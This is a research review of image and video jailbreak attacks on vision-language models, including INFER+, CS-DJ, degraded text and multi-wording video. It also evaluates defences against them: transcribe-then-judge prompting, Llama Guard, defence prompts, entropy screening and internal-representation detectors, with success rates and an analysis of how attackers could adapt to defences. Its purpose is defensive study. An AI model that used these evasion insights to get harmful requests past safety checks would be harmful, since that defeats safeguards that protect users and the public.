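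To test whether the model fails to refuse because it recognizes harm too late, researchers could run the same request as a sharp image and as a degraded one. They would then copy the part of the last input token's vector that signals harm from the sharp run to the degraded run. If timing is the problem, copying this signal into the early layers should restore the refusal, while copying it only into the late layers should have much less effect. In the sharp run, removing the signal from the early layers but restoring it later should weaken the refusal. Any such change might disrupt the model, so researchers would also need to insert a random change of the same size for comparison.

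If a gap in safety training is the cause, the model should represent the harmful meaning early enough to refuse, but still not refuse. Probes trained on degraded images instead of typed text should then detect that meaning in the early layers. If these probes detected it only in deeper layers, late recognition would be more likely.

All these comparisons would have to keep the wording and the subject of the picture fixed, or framing and relatedness could still explain the result. Researchers would also need to test nested references and blurred text separately. For example, blurred text might delay the recognition of harm, while nested references might succeed mainly because of their wording.

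## Tests of defences

Later work has built on the approaches of two defences from 2024, VLGuard and AdaShield. VLGuard fine-tunes a vision-language model on a filtered set of safety examples. AdaShield puts a safety instruction before the user's request and, according to Chen and colleagues, was a response to attacks that hide a request in the structure of an image. Both defences came before INFER+ and the experiments on degraded text. Later researchers wrote more specific instructions, or screened inputs without changing the model.

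### Transcribe, judge, then answer

Song and colleagues based a defence on their hypothesis that reading degraded text leaves a model too little capacity for the safety check. Under their prompt, Structured Cognitive Offloading, the model does the two tasks one after the other. It first writes out the text in the image, errors included. It then judges whether the transcript is harmful, paying particular attention to the final question. Finally, it refuses if the transcript is harmful and answers if not.

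They describe the procedure as a product of probabilities:

$$P(R, S, T \mid I) = P(T \mid I) \cdot P(S \mid T) \cdot P(R \mid S, T)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $T$ the transcript, $S$ the safety judgement and $R$ the response. In this formula, the judgement depends only on the transcript. But the model produces the transcript, judgement and response in a single answer, with the image still in its context, so the second factor should be $P(S \mid T, I)$ and the third $P(R \mid S, T, I)$. To remove the dependence on the image, a developer would have to send the transcript to the model again without it.

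In Song's tests on Qwen3-VL, the defence cut the success rate of attacks using low-resolution images from 67.4% to about 4%. The group reports that the defence was effective on every model tested. In a separate test on Doubao, it also cut the success rate of a high-resolution typographic attack from 3.8% to 1.0%.

A defence can reach a low success rate by refusing too much, so Song's group also ran it on 300 harmless document tasks with Qwen3-VL, Doubao and GPT-4.1. None of the three models refused any of them. If a model wrongly refused a share $p$ of such tasks, the chance of seeing no refusals in 300 would be

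$$(1 - p)^{300}$$

This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 1%, so the true rate on similar documents is probably below 1%. The answers also matched the reference text more closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-VL's average rose from 0.39 to 0.55, Doubao's from 0.35 to 0.48 and GPT-4.1's from 0.21 to 0.36. But ordinary document questions are an easy test of false refusals, because a chemical safety sheet or a news report about a bombing would be more likely to cause one.

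The main drawback is that the model's output was 102% longer on average. This is a problem for systems that use low-resolution text to save tokens. In the pxpipe example, a model that had to transcribe the 2,700-token image would write out most of the original 25,000 tokens, and providers usually charge more for output than for input.

The defence also relies on the harm being in the text. A photograph taken from a rooftop has no words to transcribe, even if the typed message makes it dangerous. Song and colleagues call their method a minimal mitigation for overload-like attacks and leave more abstract visual attacks to future work.

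### Does its success confirm overload?

The overload hypothesis predicts that separating reading from checking should restore refusals. It did, which supports the hypothesis, but the size of the drop in the attack's success rate suggests that the defence did more than remove the burden of reading. Qwen3-VL gave harmful answers to 31.4% of the same requests when they were typed, with nothing to decipher. If the defence had only removed the burden of reading, the success rate should have fallen to about that level, a drop of 36 points. It fell a further 27 points, most likely because the prompt includes instructions to look for harm and to refuse if the model finds any.

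The first 36 points of improvement also fit more than one explanation. Mismatched generalisation predicts them because a transcript turns pictured words into ordinary text tokens, the form that safety training covers best. Late recognition predicts them too, because each word the model writes goes back in at the first layer as a clear token, so its meaning no longer has to emerge from a blurred image in the deeper layers.

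Removing one step of the defence at a time would help to separate these explanations. A prompt with the safety check but no transcription would have the model read and check the input together. If this prompt worked as well as the full version, the burden of reading couldn't have been what prevented the check. Song's group ran ablations on the images and the role-play scenario, but not on the steps of the defence.

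### Three defences against INFER+

Zhang and colleagues tested INFER+ against one filter and two defence prompts. The filter, or input guard, was Llama Guard 3 Vision, a Meta model that classifies an image and its text before the main model answers. One prompt, from the FigStep paper, was written to protect against text in images, and the other, from the TVPI paper, against visual prompt injection.

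The table gives the success rate of INFER+ in percent, with the relative reduction in brackets.

| Defence | Qwen3-VL, MM-SafetyBench | Qwen3-VL, HADES | InternVL3.5, MM-SafetyBench | InternVL3.5, HADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 92.9 |
| Input guard | 34.4 (54%) | 32.2 (62%) | 51.4 (39%) | 38.5 (59%) |
| TVPI prompt | 48.8 (34%) | 64.9 (23%) | 79.5 (5%) | 91.5 (1%) |
| FigStep prompt | 12.6 (83%) | 20.3 (76%) | 40.3 (52%) | 66.2 (29%) |

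The best and worst results for the FigStep prompt are

$$\frac{74.5 - 12.6}{74.5} \approx 83\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{92.9 - 66.2}{92.9} \approx 29\%$$

The same short defence prompt therefore stopped about five in six successful attacks in one setting and fewer than one in three in another. Most of the difference is between the models, since the prompt worked much better on Qwen3-VL with both sets of requests. Its success on Qwen3-VL is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the overload hypothesis. A defence prompt gives the model more to process without simplifying the image, so if the model had no capacity left for a safety check, asking for one shouldn't have helped this much. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the prompt changes what the model uses its capacity for.

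The guard was more consistent and did better than the FigStep prompt on InternVL3.5 with HADES. But it must have missed at least one of the two INFER+ prompts for at least 51.4% of the MM-SafetyBench requests sent to InternVL3.5, because the attack could succeed only by getting past it. Having two prompts helps the attacker, since a guard that independently caught 70% of prompts would catch both for only 49% of requests (0.7 × 0.7). Zhang and colleagues didn't test plain INFER against the defences, so their results don't show whether the guard missed the dense image more often than the simpler one.

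The same guard, Llama Guard 3 Vision, was far more effective against CS-DJ. On InternVL3.5, it cut the attack's success rate from 69.7% to 6.3% on MM-SafetyBench and from 82.9% to 2.9% on HADES. The guard is itself a vision-language model, so these results show that a grid of distracting pictures doesn't generally overload such a model enough to stop it from flagging a harmful input. However, the guard may have flagged the grids because they looked odd, in which case it would also flag harmless collages.

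The choice of requests may have favoured the guard. Zhang's group had filtered them with Llama Guard 3-8B, a related model, so the test lacked requests that models of this family tend to overlook.

The published results also omit how each of the three defences affects harmless requests. A prompt that made Qwen3-VL refuse nearly every image containing text would have cut INFER+ to a low success rate too, but it would have made the model useless for reading invoices.

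Zhang's group didn't combine the guard with a prompt. The guard let through 41% (38.5 / 92.9) of the HADES attacks on InternVL3.5 that would otherwise have succeeded. If it let through the same share of the attacks that succeeded despite the FigStep prompt, the attack success rate with both defences would be about 27%. The rate could be as high as 38.5% if the two defences stopped mostly the same attacks.

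### A warning that covers video

Wang, He and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) that tells the model to treat video as a separate kind of input and scrutinise it strictly. They compared it with the FigStep prompt on three attacks. The percentages they report are consistent with 160 requests.

| Attack | No defence | FigStep prompt | Video-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
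| FigStep image | 24.3 | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| The same image repeated as a video | 25.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Video with varied wordings | 38.8 | 35.6 | 26.3 |

The video-aware prompt almost eliminated the two simple attacks, including the one that doesn't use video. So the mention of video can't be the only reason it did better than the FigStep prompt, and its stricter wording probably helped too.

Against the group's own attack, in which each frame words the request differently, the video-aware prompt reduced success by about a third. The FigStep prompt stopped only about five of the 62 successful attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. The frames contain large, legible text, so trouble reading it probably isn't why the warning fails. A safety instruction only helps if the model judges the request harmful, and the group chose wordings whose images resembled those of harmless questions. The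 paper doesn't report how often the video-aware prompt made models refuse harmless images or videos.

### Screening by entropy and file size

If dense images were dangerous because of their density, a filter that takes little compute could measure it before the image reached the model. Chen and colleagues tested this on individual tiles from CS-DJ images. The harmless class was 2,817 tiles from the web, mostly photographs, with some flyers, party invitations and a meme. The attack class was 3,756 tiles from images with matching scenes. All the tiles had the same dimensions, so size couldn't affect the result.

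The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack tile scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. File size after JPEG compression reached an AUC of 0.63. A filter based on file size that caught 80% of the attack tiles would also flag 67% of the harmless ones. If it flagged tiles independently at that rate, a harmless page with three pictures would have a 4% chance (0.33³) of getting through.

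Pixel entropy did worse, with an AUC of 0.42. A value below 0.5 means that attack tiles tended to have lower entropy than harmless ones. Each attack image contains three tiles of plain text on a simple background, which have low entropy, while photographs have high entropy throughout. Flagging low entropy instead would raise the AUC only to 0.58, and would also make road signs, slides and letters look suspicious.

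Combining the two measures raised the AUC to 0.68, but the filter then had to flag 76% of the harmless tiles to catch 80% of the attack tiles. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it can rise while the filter gets worse at the threshold a developer wants to use.

The comparison is imperfect because nine of every twelve attack tiles were generated scenes with none of the request's text. The filter therefore had to distinguish generated pictures from photographs as well as text from pictures. A test on whole images might also give a different result for INFER+, whose repeated layout is denser than a single text tile. But newspaper pages and large spreadsheets are dense too, and an attacker can change an image's entropy without changing the wording of the request.

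### What Anthropic's interface blocked

Developers also filter requests outside the model, as Anthropic's interface did in Chen's tests with variants of CS-DJ. When the variant used noise tiles, the interface returned an error or an empty response to all 313 requests, so none of Claude's apparent refusals came from the model.

With unrelated photographs, the interface blocked 4.2% of requests, Claude refused 38.7% and Claude gave some other answer to 57.1%. With scenes that matched the request, these figures were 41.5%, 23.6% and 34.8%. The overall success rate was lower with matching scenes (22% against 32%), but among requests the interface didn't block, it was slightly higher (about 38% against 33%). The second comparison is uncertain because the requests that pass a filter aren't a random sample.

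The logs don't show what triggered the blocks. Density can't explain all of them, since shuffling the matching scenes among requests cut the blocked share to 1% but hardly changed the images' density. All the requests were harmful, so the test doesn't show whether the interface would block noise images attached to harmless questions.

### Detecting harm in the model's own vectors

A detector can also use the vectors the model computes while reading the input. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (December 2025) describes two detectors of this kind. Both take the vector of the last input token at a middle layer, before the model has written anything. This avoids a problem with Song's probes, which used a token from the response and so may have detected the refusal itself.

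To choose the layer, the researchers used pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with nearly identical wording, and looked for layers that separated the two groups. A small trained network then reduces each vector to 256 numbers. One detector compares the result $z$ with stored examples:

$$s = \lVert z - z_{50}^{\text{harmless}} \rVert - \lVert z - z_{50}^{\text{harmful}} \rVert$$

The two terms in the score are the input's distances to the 50th-nearest harmless example and the 50th-nearest harmful one. A high score means the input is closer to the harmful examples. The other detector treats each collection of examples as a cloud of points and measures the input's distance to the nearest harmless and harmful clouds, accounting for their shapes.

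Using harmful examples as well as harmless ones matters because an unusual input isn't necessarily dangerous. JailDAM, an earlier detector, learns only what harmless inputs look like. When researchers added harmless material from new fields, such as questions about medical images, the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 94.9% to 56.9%. Unfamiliar invoices or engineering drawings could easily cause the same problem.

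The new detectors were trained on some types of attack and tested on another. The table shows percentages averaged over 20 runs, for one of the better layers in each case.

| Model and detector | AUC | Harmful inputs caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, nearest examples | 97.7 | 94.1 | 10.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6, clouds | 98.6 | 97.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, nearest examples | 96.3 | 96.1 | 17.8 |
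| Qwen2.5-VL, clouds | 98.1 | 98.2 | 24.2 |

These AUCs are far better than those of the density screen, but the false alarms would be a serious problem in use. Half of the test inputs were harmful, whereas most real requests aren't. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, the detector with the fewest false alarms would catch 94 of them but also flag about 1,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct.

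The paper suggests setting a stricter threshold, so that fewer than 1% of harmless requests trigger an alarm, and argues that the detectors would still catch most attacks because their AUC is high. That is probably true to some extent, but a high AUC doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate at a strict threshold. The false-alarm rates also varied a lot between runs, which the researchers attribute to training a network of about a million parameters on only 2,000 examples.

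The detectors add 4.0% to 5.5% to LLaVA's processing time for an input, and they can stop a request before the model generates any text. This overhead is lower than that of Song's method, which doubles the output. However, the detectors need access to the model's internals, so a developer can use them but a customer of a closed model can't.

If such a detector caught attacks that the model answers, the model must have represented something about the harm before its first word and still failed to refuse. That would favour a gap in safety training over a failure to recognise harm. The detection rates don't establish this, because they include harmful inputs that the model would have refused anyway. Dense and degraded images would be a particularly useful test, because Song's probes detected harm in degraded text only in deeper layers, and a detector that uses a middle layer might miss it.

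### Attackers who adapt

In most of these tests, the defender could adapt to a known attack. Wang, He and colleagues wrote their video-aware prompt knowing how their own attack worked, and the prompt still let through more than a quarter of attempts. On LLaVA, the two detectors failed against attacks that build up over several messages until the researchers added five to ten examples of such attacks to the training data. This result is encouraging for a developer who notices a new attack quickly, but it provides little evidence about how the detectors would perform against an attacker who knows how they work and looks for inputs they miss, a risk the paper acknowledges.

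Testing a defence on a type of attack absent from its training, as the detection paper does, measures whether the defence generalises. An adaptive test is harder to pass because the attacker can try many inputs against the defended system and keep those that work. Chen and colleagues recommend such tests before anyone deploys a defence based on their findings. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, Claude and Qwen3-VL always followed the three-step prompt in their tests, but warn that this might not hold for other prompts or systems.

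The FigStep prompt and Llama Guard already existed when Zhang's group built INFER+, so an attacker could have tuned the attack against them. The group describes tuning it only on undefended models. Retuning might not change much on InternVL3.5, where random settings did almost as well as tuned ones. Tuning helped more on Qwen3-VL, and INFER+ failed on 87% of MM-SafetyBench requests with the FigStep prompt in place, so retuning has plenty of room to improve the attack. The 12.6% success rate is therefore best read as a minimum for an attacker who can test against the defended model, since that attacker could reuse the original prompts if retuning didn't help.
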